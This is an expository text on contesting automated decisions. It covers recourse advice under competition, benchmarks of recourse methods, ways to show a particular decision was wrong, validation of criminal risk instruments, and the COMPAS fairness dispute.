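A change that satisfies every known model can still fail on a new one. In another of Jabbari's experiments, a search for the smallest change that 12 neural networks would all accept often found one. But when Jabbari tried these changes on 50 new networks, all 50 accepted them in at most 2% of cases. This is probably because the smallest change stops right at the edge of approval, where a slightly different model can easily reject it. Searches that used all of the allowed change to get further past the edge did much better on most of the data sets.

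### Competing for a fixed number of places

Advice can also fail because other people follow it. Suppose a lender has money for four loans, and its four best applicants score 70, 60, 50 and 40. It tells three refused applicants how to reach 40, and all three do. Four people now score 40 and compete for the one remaining loan, so each has a one in four chance if the lender draws lots.

*Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) simulated this situation with four real data sets and two artificial ones. In the main tests, the system accepted the top 40% and everyone followed the advice they received. People told to reach the original cut-off put in effort but were little more likely to be accepted than if they had done nothing.

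One remedy is to give people a higher target. Jabbari compared a single target for everyone with personal targets, and also tried advising only some of the people who could reach their targets. Personal targets produced the highest acceptance rates but often demanded more effort. In one simulation with Californian income data, 51.4% of the people initially rejected were accepted with personal targets, at an average effort of 1.11 on the study's scale. With a single target, about the same share were accepted at an average effort of 0.61.

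Acceptance rates make these policies look more useful than they are, because they cover only the people the system first rejected. When the number of places is fixed, each of these people who succeeds displaces someone who would otherwise have been accepted. The simulations also assume that accepted people do nothing to defend their places. A higher target might still be worthwhile if it leads people to make real improvements, such as gaining a qualification, but otherwise the effort only changes who gets accepted.

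A policy that chooses whom to advise can also treat groups unequally. In a simulation with US census data, the policy that advised only some people recommended action to 83.9% of the eligible men and 66.7% of the eligible women. Its objective did not require it to treat men and women equally.

### How the methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues reran 27 recourse methods under the same conditions, using four data sets and up to 50 refused people in each test. No method was best overall. The table shows five of the methods on the Give Me Some Credit data set, which has 20 features per file in this benchmark. Distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1.

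| Method | Success, linear model | Success, neural network | Features changed, neural network | Distance, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter (nearest file) | 100% | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 |
| Growing Spheres (widens the search until a file passes) | 100% | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 |
| FACE (stays close to real people's files) | 86% | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 |
| DiCE (offers varied options) | 100% | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 |
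| ROAR (prepares for a changed model) | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 |

The method of Wachter and colleagues required the smallest changes but failed for 30% of the people the neural network had refused. ROAR succeeded every time, but it changed all 20 features, including sex and age group, which the benchmark was supposed to keep fixed. Some of its successes would therefore be useless as advice.

A method's results on one data set are a poor guide to its results on another. LARR had a perfect record in the test with the corrected German data but failed for every person on a neural network trained to predict reoffending. Published results were not always reliable either. When Ahmed and colleagues repeated the original experiments, 57 of 58 figures for one method came within 15% of the published values, but only 36 of ROAR's 72 did.

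Speed is less of an obstacle than Ahmed and colleagues suggest. DiCE took almost six minutes for 50 people, or about seven seconds each. That is slow for a website that gives instant answers, but easily fast enough for preparing a refusal letter.

The benchmark leaves out causal methods, which its developers plan to add, and covers only tabular data. Its results therefore do not extend to a general-purpose model that reads bank statements and a covering letter, because even listing the possible changes to those documents would be difficult.

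None of these studies followed refused applicants who made the recommended changes and applied again. They measured effort as a distance between files, which Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge is only a stand-in for what a person can actually do. The closest evidence comes from the Kenyan app and the college application task described earlier, where people saw the rule but received no specific advice. Nobody in either study was asked to make a change as hard as earning another $8,000 a year.

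## How to show that a particular decision was wrong

The applicant in the loan example may learn that her debt payments led to the refusal, and that the lender would have approved her if those payments had been 20% of her income. Neither fact shows that the lender made a mistake. People with heavy debts may well default more often, so the lender may have judged her correctly. To contest the refusal on the ground that she is a good risk, she needs evidence that she would have repaid, or that her true circumstances did not justify refusing her.

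### Two ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues judge a decision by the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches the truth, as when a bank refuses someone who would have defaulted. The bank cannot know this in advance, so it can only aim for a decision that is *epistemically correct*, meaning the one that the person's true features warrant:

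approve if p(x) > τ, otherwise refuse

Here p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, and τ is again the threshold. The bank has only its model's estimate and its record of the person, and an error in either can lead to the wrong decision.

Suppose a bank with a threshold of 80% refuses three people.

| True chance of repaying, given her features | What she would have done | Did her features warrant refusal? | Did refusal match the truth? |
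|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Repaid | No | No |
| 70% | Repaid | Yes | No |
| 90% | Defaulted | No | Yes |

Freiesleben and colleagues regard a mistake about the truth as the stronger ground for reversal. It is also harder to prove in lending, because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A student accused of cheating has a better chance of proving a mistake, because whether she cheated is a matter of past fact and there may be records of how she worked.

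They also define two weaker findings about people with features close to hers. *Somewhere contestability* means the model makes a wrong decision about at least one such possible person. *Somewhere inaccuracy* means it gives at least one such person a wrong probability, even if every decision is right. Most models have errors of this kind, so finding one is weak evidence that a particular refusal was a mistake.

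### What an explanation can prove

An explanation describes what a model does. To conclude that the model is wrong, a person also needs a belief about what it ought to do. Selbst and Barocas (2018) observe in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that people usually rely on intuition for this step without acknowledging it.

Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. Most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. The tree was also a poor model. It classified 68% of test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

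They examine how much such a conflict proves when it comes from a counterfactual explanation, as it does here, or from two other methods, LIME and Anchors. *LIME* runs the model on many slightly altered versions of a person's file and fits a weighted sum to the results. The sign of each weight shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the estimate. *Anchors* looks for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision among similar files. In the loan example, debt payments of at least 27% of income would be an anchor for applicants who earn up to $45,000 and have up to three years in the job, because the formula refuses everyone in that group with payments that high.

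| Explanation | Belief that it might contradict | What the conflict can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Very similar people should get the same decision | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |
| LIME | A higher income should not lower the chance of repaying | A wrong probability somewhere nearby |
| Anchors | Certain facts should be enough for approval | A wrong decision somewhere nearby |

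These results hold only if the belief is correct. LIME's weighted sum must also fit the model closely enough, and the facts in the anchor must overlap enough with those that should justify the opposite decision.

Even a correct belief does not prove that the decision about a particular person was wrong. In a counterexample from Freiesleben and colleagues, each applicant has a single feature that equals their true chance of repaying. The lender should approve anyone with a chance of at least 50%, but its faulty model approves people whose chance is between 25% and 75%.

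| True chance of repaying | Correct decision | Model's estimate | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuse | 40% | Refuse |
| 26% | Refuse | 52% | Approve |
| 60% | Approve | 80% | Approve |
| 65% | Approve | 70% | Approve |

The applicant at 20% learns that the lender would have approved her at 26%. She is right that two such similar people should get the same decision, but both should have been refused, so the lender's mistake was to approve the person at 26%. The last two rows show the limit of LIME. The model's estimate falls as the true chance rises, which is clearly an error, yet approval is correct for both people.

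Such a conflict can still justify a review. If two people should get the same decision and don't, one of the decisions must be wrong, and it could easily be hers. That would probably satisfy Huang and Grote's triggering standard, which requires only a serious possibility of error. But a close counterfactual is weaker evidence than it looks, because every cut-off separates some people who are almost identical, and she may have been just below it. The German applicant has a better argument, since borrowing more should not make anyone a safer customer.

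Freiesleben and colleagues accept that explanations can be a starting point for a challenge. Wachter and colleagues, quoted by Huang and Grote, say that counterfactuals give people valuable information for exercising their right to contest a decision. That is consistent with people needing further evidence. People value machine learning partly because it finds relationships that defy intuition, so a surprising rule may be sound. For further evidence, Selbst and Barocas recommend asking how and why the developers built the model as they did. Asking this about the German tree would have revealed that nobody had limited its depth, which let it fit chance patterns in the training data.

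### When the complaint is about the model

Explanations can prove more in discrimination cases, because how the model would have treated an applicant if she were a man is a fact about the model. No description of the model can establish whether she would repay, since that is a fact about her. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside, which is one reason they are more pessimistic about explanations than Huang and Grote.

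Huang and Grote survey three types of failure: discrimination, patterns that do not apply to the person, and errors in data or formulas. They find counterfactual explanations most useful for exposing discrimination, provided the person gets the right one. Kenji, their invented job applicant, would have been hired if he had had one more year of experience, or if he had been white. The employer may regard the extra year as the smaller change and mention only that. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, because race is not a legitimate reason for rejecting him.

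A counterfactual does not by itself show that a decision was wrong if the feature it identifies is lawful to use. Even if a what-if query had confirmed that Kyle Behm was denied an interview because of his personality test, he would still have had to show that his bipolar disorder lowered his result and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point, and his case would have been weaker without them.

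Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use *abductive explanations*, which are similar to Anchors but stricter. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever else is in the file. A decision usually has several such explanations. If all of them include the person's sex, changing only her sex would reverse the decision, which proves that her sex mattered. An auditor would need the full model to find all the explanations.

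Sonna and Grastien extend the method to *proxies*, permitted features that reveal a forbidden one. In their example from the German credit data, a model approves a loan for a man called Yahya. The explanation leaves out his sex but includes being single and wanting a car loan. No single woman in the data wanted a car loan, so the explanation applies only to men, and Sonna and Grastien conclude that the model approved him mainly because of his sex. That conclusion goes too far, because the absence of such women from the data does not show that the model would refuse one if she applied.

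### Wrong data

Suppose the applicant pays $7,200 a year on her debts, or 18% of her income, but the lender recorded 30%. Her correct score is 80 − 54 + 20 = 46, which is above the cut-off of 40, so the lender has no basis for the refusal under its own rule.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a decision is epistemically wrong if the person can establish her true data and the model would decide differently with it. They assume that the model decides correctly when its data is correct. A lender that still uses the model can hardly deny this assumption. The applicant doesn't have to show that the model is unfair or that she would certainly repay.

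She does have to show that the mistake changed the result. If her true debt payments were 22% of her income, her score would be 80 − 66 + 20 = 34, and the refusal would stand despite a large error in her file. To show this, she needs the formula, a what-if query or a new run of the system on the corrected data.

Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, had none of these. A parole board refused to release him despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The board based its refusal on a high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. He found an error in one of the inputs, but the company treated the weights of the inputs as proprietary, so he could not explain how much the error mattered. He went back to the board the next year with the same faulty score.

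A counterfactual explanation may expose wrong data, but only by luck. Huang and Grote describe Aisha, an invented mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough, she can calculate that hers already is. If it mentions her savings instead, she won't learn about the mistake. Huang and Grote recommend that banks ask applicants to check their records. Aisha should see the ratio as well as her debts and income, because the bank could have recorded her debts and income correctly but used the wrong formula to calculate the ratio.

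Wrong data is probably the most practical ground for contesting a decision's accuracy. A bank statement or a letter from a former creditor can prove the true figure, and the lender can then rerun the application without collecting new evidence about its model.

### Evidence that the features leave out

A lender with an accurate file and a good model can still refuse someone who would repay, because the model uses only a fixed list of features. The loan formula, for example, ignores savings, so an applicant with enough in the bank to cover the whole loan could reasonably argue that the lender should consider that money. Freiesleben and colleagues call such information *overruling evidence* if it would change the correct decision. Their example is a student accused of cheating who produces handwritten notes, early drafts and the document's version history.

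This kind of evidence is often the closest a person can get to showing that the decision maker was wrong about the truth, but it is hard to weigh. The lender has no data on how savings affect repayment among people otherwise like her, so she has to persuade an employee that her savings raise her chance of repaying above the threshold. She will also mention only facts that help her, and a careful lender will allow for that.

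Freiesleben and colleagues support their case with a theorem that ideal models make no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. Their proof works for a threshold of 50%, but the result can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender requires a more than 90% chance of repayment, and 100 applicants each have a 91% chance. The lender approves all of them and can expect 9 defaults. New evidence then shows that 50 have a 97% chance and the other 50 an 85% chance. The lender now refuses the second group, of whom 42.5 would have repaid on average, and can expect 1.5 defaults in the first. The expected number of wrong decisions has risen from 9 to 44.

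The lender is still better off. A threshold of 90% makes sense if a default costs nine times as much as turning away a good borrower. With those costs, the lender's expected losses fall from 81 to 56. The argument for considering all the evidence therefore holds if it is about the cost of mistakes rather than their number. But some good borrowers lose their loans when the lender considers more evidence, so a general policy of collecting it would not help every applicant.

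Showing Huang and Grote's second type of failure, a pattern that does not apply to the person, also requires outside evidence. A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, an invented patient, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual explanation shows that the prediction depends on his vegan diet. Vegan diets can cause fatigue by leaving people short of iron. Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he argues that the pattern does not apply to him.

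The explanation helped him see which fact to bring up, though he needed medical knowledge to recognise its importance. But he has not shown that the prediction is wrong. Thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue, so his risk may be high for a different reason. Similarly, an applicant can refute the lender's reasoning without showing that she would repay.

### Disagreement among equally good models

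Developers make many choices that could reasonably have gone another way, such as which random numbers to start the training process with. Suppose a lender could have built 100 equally good models from the same data, of which 35 would approve an applicant and 65 would refuse her. Freiesleben and colleagues treat the smaller share, 35%, as a lower bound on the chance of an epistemic error, assuming her data is accurate.

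If her features warrant approval, the 65 models that refuse her are wrong; if they warrant refusal, the 35 that approve her are wrong. Either way, a model drawn at random has at least a 35% chance of being wrong about her.

That is not the chance that a refusal she has already received was wrong. The 65 models that refuse her are all right if her features warrant refusal and all wrong if they warrant approval, so that chance is either zero or 100%. The proof holds the correct decision fixed and varies only the model, so it cannot show which case is hers.

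To estimate the chance that her refusal was wrong, someone would have to know how often approval is correct for people on whom the models split this way. The table shows the estimated chance for several possible rates.

| How often approval is correct for such people | Chance that a random model is wrong | Chance that a refusal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | 0% |
| 20% | 41% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
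| 100% | 65% | 100% |

The lender could look for evidence in its past loans. If borrowers on whom the models split 35 to 65 repaid more often than its threshold requires, it should not be refusing such people as a group. But it only knows what happened to those it approved, who may have been better risks in ways the data does not record. It could get more reliable evidence by approving some applicants with this split at random. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes reconciling models that disagree by using data held back from training, starting with the pairs that disagree most. This could improve the estimates, but it would not show whether the people the lender refused would have repaid.

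The bound also does not depend on which side has the majority. If 80 of the 100 models would approve the applicant, the smaller share is 20%, compared with 35% if 35 would, even though her case is much stronger with 80. She should therefore ask how many models would approve her. If 35 would, she has a reason to request a human review, and if 80 would, the lender would need a good reason for preferring the model that refused her.

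### Who could build the other models

An applicant cannot build 100 models herself, because she would need the records of thousands of other borrowers. The lender, the company that developed its model, or an auditor with access to the data could build them. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose that developers give lenders and other users a tool for checking how much the models disagree about each person. They call the share of models in the minority the *conflict ratio* and recommend that a human examine cases where it is high.

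Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that their proposal could help developers comply with the AI Act, which requires information about accuracy for "specific persons". The Act also mentions groups of persons, so a developer might reply that separate accuracy figures for men and women are enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues accept that their proposal goes beyond the current duties of organisations that use such systems.

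To build the set, a developer retrains the model on random resamples of the data and with different settings, then keeps every version that is nearly as accurate as the best one. Using data on US defendants, Frohnapfel and colleagues found some disagreement among 500 models about 48% of people. An exhaustive search produced more than two million models, with some disagreement about 52% of people. A conflict ratio of zero in a small set therefore does not prove that all good models agree.

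The developer also has to decide what "nearly as accurate" means. In a test with US employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues included models up to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best, which was right 77.6% of the time. A lender could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not equally good. Freiesleben and colleagues would draw the models at random from those the developer might plausibly have chosen, without looking at the applicant's file. This would stop either side from searching for models that support its case.

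Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used a much narrower margin of about one percentage point. They studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending, and built 78 alternative scoring models. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. The results differed mostly for people close to the cut-off.

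The models sometimes agreed on a prediction that turned out to be wrong. Singh and Castillo's error rates imply that all 78 models predicted reoffending for 27.8% of the people who did not reoffend within five years. The features may still have warranted those predictions. None of these people could have challenged their scores by pointing to disagreement among the models.

When the models do disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo suggest giving him the lowest risk score that any model produces, without requiring him to challenge the decision. They compare this to the legal principle of resolving doubt in favour of the defendant, and describe it as a built-in appeal for people who lack the information to bring their own.

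The table compares this policy's results with the average results of single scoring models, which Singh and Castillo built without trying to equalise error rates between groups.

| | Single models | Lowest of 78 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders the system missed | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Average accuracy across the two groups | 70.0% | 70.6% |

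The policy protects more people from a mistaken high score but misses more of those who go on to reoffend. Singh and Castillo defend this trade-off because a mistaken high score can lead to the person being punished. Their argument is harder to apply to loans. If a lender approved everyone whom at least one of 100 models would approve, it would help some good borrowers but also lend to more people who could not repay, leaving them with debts and damaged credit records.

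## How to check whether a risk instrument is valid

Courts, parole boards and prisons use *risk instruments*, which are scored questionnaires or models that estimate the chance of an outcome such as reoffending. Researchers check how often these predictions come true through *validation*, in which they compare many people's scores with what those people later did. Anyone challenging a score can use a validation study to find out how much weight it deserves, even a prisoner whom all 78 of Singh and Castillo's models classed as likely to reoffend.

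### Following people after the score

A validation study takes people whom an instrument has already scored, follows them for a set period, often one to five years, and records who reoffends. The study should not include people whose records the developer used to build the instrument, because an instrument usually appears more accurate on the data it was built from.

Researchers testing a risk instrument have to decide what counts as reoffending. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 36 validation studies, whose outcomes ranged from any arrest to a new conviction or a return to prison. Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a tool that predicts them well may partly be predicting police attention. Most of the US studies also used only one state's records, so they counted people arrested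 only in another state as not having reoffended.

Decisions based on the scores can also distort the results. When people are imprisoned because of high scores, nobody learns what they would have done if released, as with refused borrowers. When a probation officer gives high scorers extra help and it works, the tool's predictions look less accurate.

### Counting the errors

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people for two years, and 300 reoffend. The instrument had flagged 350 people as high risk, of whom 165 reoffended.

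| | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 165 | 185 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 135 | 515 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

These counts produce several rates that people often confuse.

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged people who did not reoffend | 185 / 350 | 53% |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged (false positive rate) | 185 / 700 | 26% |
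| Reoffenders whom the tool missed (false negative rate) | 135 / 300 | 45% |
| Unflagged people who reoffended | 135 / 650 | 21% |
| Correct predictions overall | 680 / 1,000 | 68% |

An agency defending the tool could correctly say that it wrongly flags only 26% of people who do not reoffend, while a defence lawyer could correctly say that 53% of the people it flags do not reoffend. The tool's overall accuracy is 68%, slightly below the 70% that would result from predicting that nobody will reoffend.

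A flag is informative but weak evidence about any one person. Of the people flagged, 47% reoffended, compared with 30% of everyone and 21% of those not flagged. A judge who assumed that every flagged person would reoffend would be wrong about most of them.

She cannot conclude that the tool made a mistake about her, since more than half of the 350 would not reoffend even if each had a true chance of 47%. Her own chance may also differ from 47%, since the flagged group includes people just above the cut-off and people far above it.

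Chance affects the figures as well. With 350 flagged people, the 47% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way. If only 50 of them were women, the margin for women would be about 14 points, so a study with many people overall can still have too few in a particular group to give a precise figure for it.

### Ranking people and estimating their risk

Most studies summarise an instrument with its *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

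In the example, there are 300 × 700 = 210,000 ways to pair a reoffender with a non-reoffender. In 165 × 515 = 84,975 of them, the tool flagged only the reoffender. In another 100,050, it treated both people alike, and each of these ties counts as half:

AUC = (84,975 + 50,025) / 210,000 ≈ 0.64

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure whether the tool gets the level of risk right. Suppose the manual gives flagged people a 70% chance of reoffending. The AUC is still 0.64, but the tool predicts 245 reoffenders among the 350 flagged people, when 165 actually reoffended. This is a failure of *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Researchers often measure calibration by dividing the expected number of reoffenders by the observed number, which gives 245 / 165 ≈ 1.5 here. A well-calibrated tool has a ratio close to 1.

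Calibration matters most when a judge reads a score as a probability, but some scores are not probabilities. COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Glenn Rodríguez case, converts raw scores into ranks from 1 to 10 by comparing each person with a reference population. A rank of 8 therefore does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending. The same raw score could also get a different rank in another county.

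Some instruments rely on an interviewer's judgement, for example about a person's attitudes or drinking. Researchers test this by having two people score the same cases and measuring how well they agree, usually on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the figures Fazel and colleagues found were between 0.70 and 0.90. At 0.70, about 30% of the variation in scores comes from something other than real differences between the people scored. The review found only one relevant estimate for COMPAS and none for two other widely used tools. A person who thinks an interviewer misjudged her may therefore find no published evidence of how often that happens.

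### What the published studies found

The review by Fazel and colleagues covered 11 tools that courts commonly use in sentencing. For its main results, it counted only studies with more than 500 people and no author who had helped develop the tool. The AUCs in these 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75.

| Tool | Qualifying studies | Median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LSI-R (general reoffending) | 6 | 0.65 |
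| PCL-R (psychopathy checklist) | 2 | 0.62 |
| PCRA (US federal supervision) | 2 | 0.73 |
| Static-99 (sexual reoffending) | 4 | 0.66 |

The COMPAS and LS/CMI tools each had one qualifying study. The tool in the worked example, with an AUC of 0.64, would be fairly typical.

Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In the larger one, which followed 17,455 men, Static-99 predicted 1.9 times as many sexual reoffenders as the researchers observed. Arrests in other states that the study missed could explain part of that gap. The ratio in the smaller study was 1.3, but this estimate was so uncertain that the tool could have been well calibrated.

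There is also less independent evidence than the number of studies suggests. Developers took part in only 9 of the 36 studies, but those 9 covered about 70% of the people followed. Two of the 11 tools had been tested only by their developers, and two had no eligible studies. Studies with developers among the authors typically reported higher AUCs, as did small studies. Fazel and colleagues attribute the shortage of independent evidence partly to funding, since most of the money comes from government agencies, many of which commission developers to evaluate their own tools.

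The review rated 14 of the 16 main studies at high risk of bias. But it used a checklist designed for medicine, which it acknowledges may be too strict for research on crime.

Small samples are a problem beyond sentencing. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, a 2023 review, found 50 studies of tools used with psychiatric patients, averaging 209 people each. *Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) counted more than 200 instruments for assessing violence risk in criminal justice and forensic psychiatry, so a challenger may well find that no independent researcher has tested the one used on her.

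### Testing a tool where it is used

An instrument that worked in one place may fail in another because the people, police and courts differ. It can also become less accurate in the same place as these change. Agencies therefore need to validate it locally and repeat the validation from time to time.

The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to help assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, who worked for the tool's developer, validated it there in 2020. Severson (2026) tested it again on 40,170 bookings between April 2021 and December 2024, in a draft report for the jail titled *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*. Severson tested how well COMPAS predicts misconduct in the jail, so the results don't show how well it predicts crime after release.

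| Security level | Bookings with recorded misconduct | Average stay | Incidents per 1,000 months in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

The second column overstates how well the tool works, because people in maximum security stayed nearly three times as long as those in minimum and had more time to get into trouble. Misconduct was nearly three times as common in maximum security, but per month in custody, people there were involved in only 17% more incidents. The tool was better at predicting whether someone would have any incident at all. After adjusting for length of stay, the odds of that were still 2.35 times as high in maximum security as in minimum.

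The AUC was 0.585. Severson points out that this probably understates how well the underlying score predicts misconduct, because the calculation used only the three security levels. But the jail acts on those levels, and 73% of bookings classed as maximum security involved no recorded misconduct. Severson counted every recorded accusation as misconduct, which gave an overall rate of 14.4%. Counting only accusations the jail upheld would have given 8.9%.

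Whether an AUC of 0.585 is acceptable depends on which labels are used. According to Severson, the developer's 2019 guidance calls AUCs from 0.55 to 0.63 "fair" and those above 0.64 "good", while a 2016 paper by its own researchers reserved "good" for values above 0.70. Under the 2019 guidance, the tool in the worked example would just qualify as "good", even though 53% of the people it flags do not reoffend. A challenger should ask for the error rates at the cut-off the agency uses.

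Local testing can also reveal a problem that the agency can fix. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* (Beaudry, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested OxRec, a tool developed in Sweden, on 1,770 people. OxRec ranked them fairly well, with an AUC of 0.71, but the researchers had to adjust its probabilities to match English reoffending rates. An English prisoner assessed with the unadjusted version would have had a good argument against the percentage on his report, though the ranking was sound. The study was not independent by the 2022 review's standard, because Seena Fazel helped develop OxRec and is an author of the study. Fazel is also an author of the review, which describes OxRec as one of the better tools.

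### Whether something simpler would do as well

A validation study can also compare an instrument with alternatives, such as a judge's predictions or a short public formula. If either would predict equally well, an agency has less reason to use a secret tool.

For *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Participants predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years and were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A formula with only two features, which Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* lists as age and the number of previous convictions, performed almost identically to COMPAS.

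Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, now operates as equivant. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* objected that Dressel and Farid had not tested their results on an independent sample. It also rejected their description of COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because most of those questions assess a person's needs and do not affect the risk score.

Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). Under similar conditions, they got almost the same result: people were 64% accurate and COMPAS was 65% accurate. But they argued that the original design had made the task unusually easy. Participants saw only five relevant facts about each defendant and learned after every prediction whether they were right, while judges read long files and may never learn whether they were right.

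The people did worse when Lin and colleagues changed these conditions. Only 11% of defendants were rearrested for violent crime, and COMPAS's predictions were right 89% of the time. Participants were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it, because they overestimated the risk. COMPAS was no more accurate than a prediction that nobody would be rearrested.

Lin and colleagues' test with the LSI-R was more informative because it compared rankings. Participants read detailed descriptions of defendants and received no feedback. The half they considered riskiest included 58% of those who were later imprisoned again, while the LSI-R's riskiest half included 74%. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these results.

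Lin and colleagues weakened the claim that untrained people predict as well as risk instruments, but they did not strengthen the case for a complex or secret instrument, because their own simple statistical models matched or beat the existing tools. Neither team tested judges, so a defendant cannot use either study to show that her judge would have done better or worse without the score.

### ProPublica and the developer of COMPAS

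COMPAS became the best-known example of an opaque risk instrument in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed the scores of more than 10,000 people arrested in Broward County. The dispute that followed is no longer current evidence of the tool's accuracy, but it is still useful for judging how far outsiders can challenge a score whose formula they cannot see.

*Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article, summarises ProPublica's finding that Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled higher risk by COMPAS. White defendants who did reoffend were labelled low risk almost twice as often as Black defendants who did. EPIC, a US privacy group, notes that ProPublica also found that only 20% of the people COMPAS predicted would commit violent crimes did so. That was still roughly twice the rate for all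 defendants in the data, about 11% of whom were rearrested for violence.

*Response to ProPublica*, by the developer equivant, rejected the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. It relied on *predictive parity*, which means that people with high scores reoffend at about the same rate in each group. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by outside researchers, also called ProPublica's statistics faulty.

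Both sides' figures can be correct. In this invented example, a tool assesses 1,000 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 300 | 120 |
| Flagged people who reoffended | 60% | 60% |
| Non-reoffenders whom the tool flagged | 40% | 11% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than three times as likely to receive one. The rates are tied together by arithmetic:

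false positive rate = [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

Here r is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and s is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. If r differs between two groups, an imperfect tool that has the same v and s for both must have different false positive rates for them. Northpointe accused ProPublica of neglecting the difference in reoffending rates, and ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that its statistical analysis had accounted for that difference.

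A court would have to decide which rate matters, because more data could not settle that. A defendant who wants to avoid an undeserved flag has reason to care about the false positive rate, while a judge deciding how much weight to give a flag will look at the share of flagged people who reoffend.

### Rebuilding the formula from outside

ProPublica also compared defendants of similar age, sex and criminal history, and concluded that being Black still led to a higher score. That claim is about how COMPAS works, so anyone with the formula could have checked it. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to reconstruct enough of the formula to check the claim, and reported the results in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

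They started from the developer's guide for practitioners, which gave an equation for the violence score. The equation subtracted a fixed amount for each year of a person's age and added points for things such as a history of violence. Someone arrested for the first time, with no other risk factors, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation was right, the lowest score at each age, plotted against age, would form a straight line. The scores instead formed a curve that fell steeply for young people and flattened for older ones.

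This undermined ProPublica's comparison, which had sorted defendants into three broad age bands. The median age in the data was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, so a difference caused by age within a band could look like one caused by race. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted the age curve from the scores, adding race to their models barely improved predictions of what remained. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

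That conclusion is also uncertain, because Rudin and colleagues had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, and they could not explain most of what remained of the scores. They acknowledge that only the developer could confirm their hypotheses.

Rudin and colleagues also found people with long records and surprisingly low scores. One man with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery, had the lowest possible violence score. According to the published description, this should have been impossible unless someone had entered his data wrongly or left it out. Without the formula, they could not tell whether his score was an error.

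They suspect that such errors are common. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, a questionnaire with 137 questions would contain 1.4 mistakes on average, and about a quarter of people would have none. That is fewer than they suggest, as they argue that at this rate almost everyone's questionnaire of 100 or more questions could contain several. The violence score uses at most 26 of the questions, so up to about 23% of those scores would include a mistake. That is a good reason for anyone with a score to check the answers behind it.

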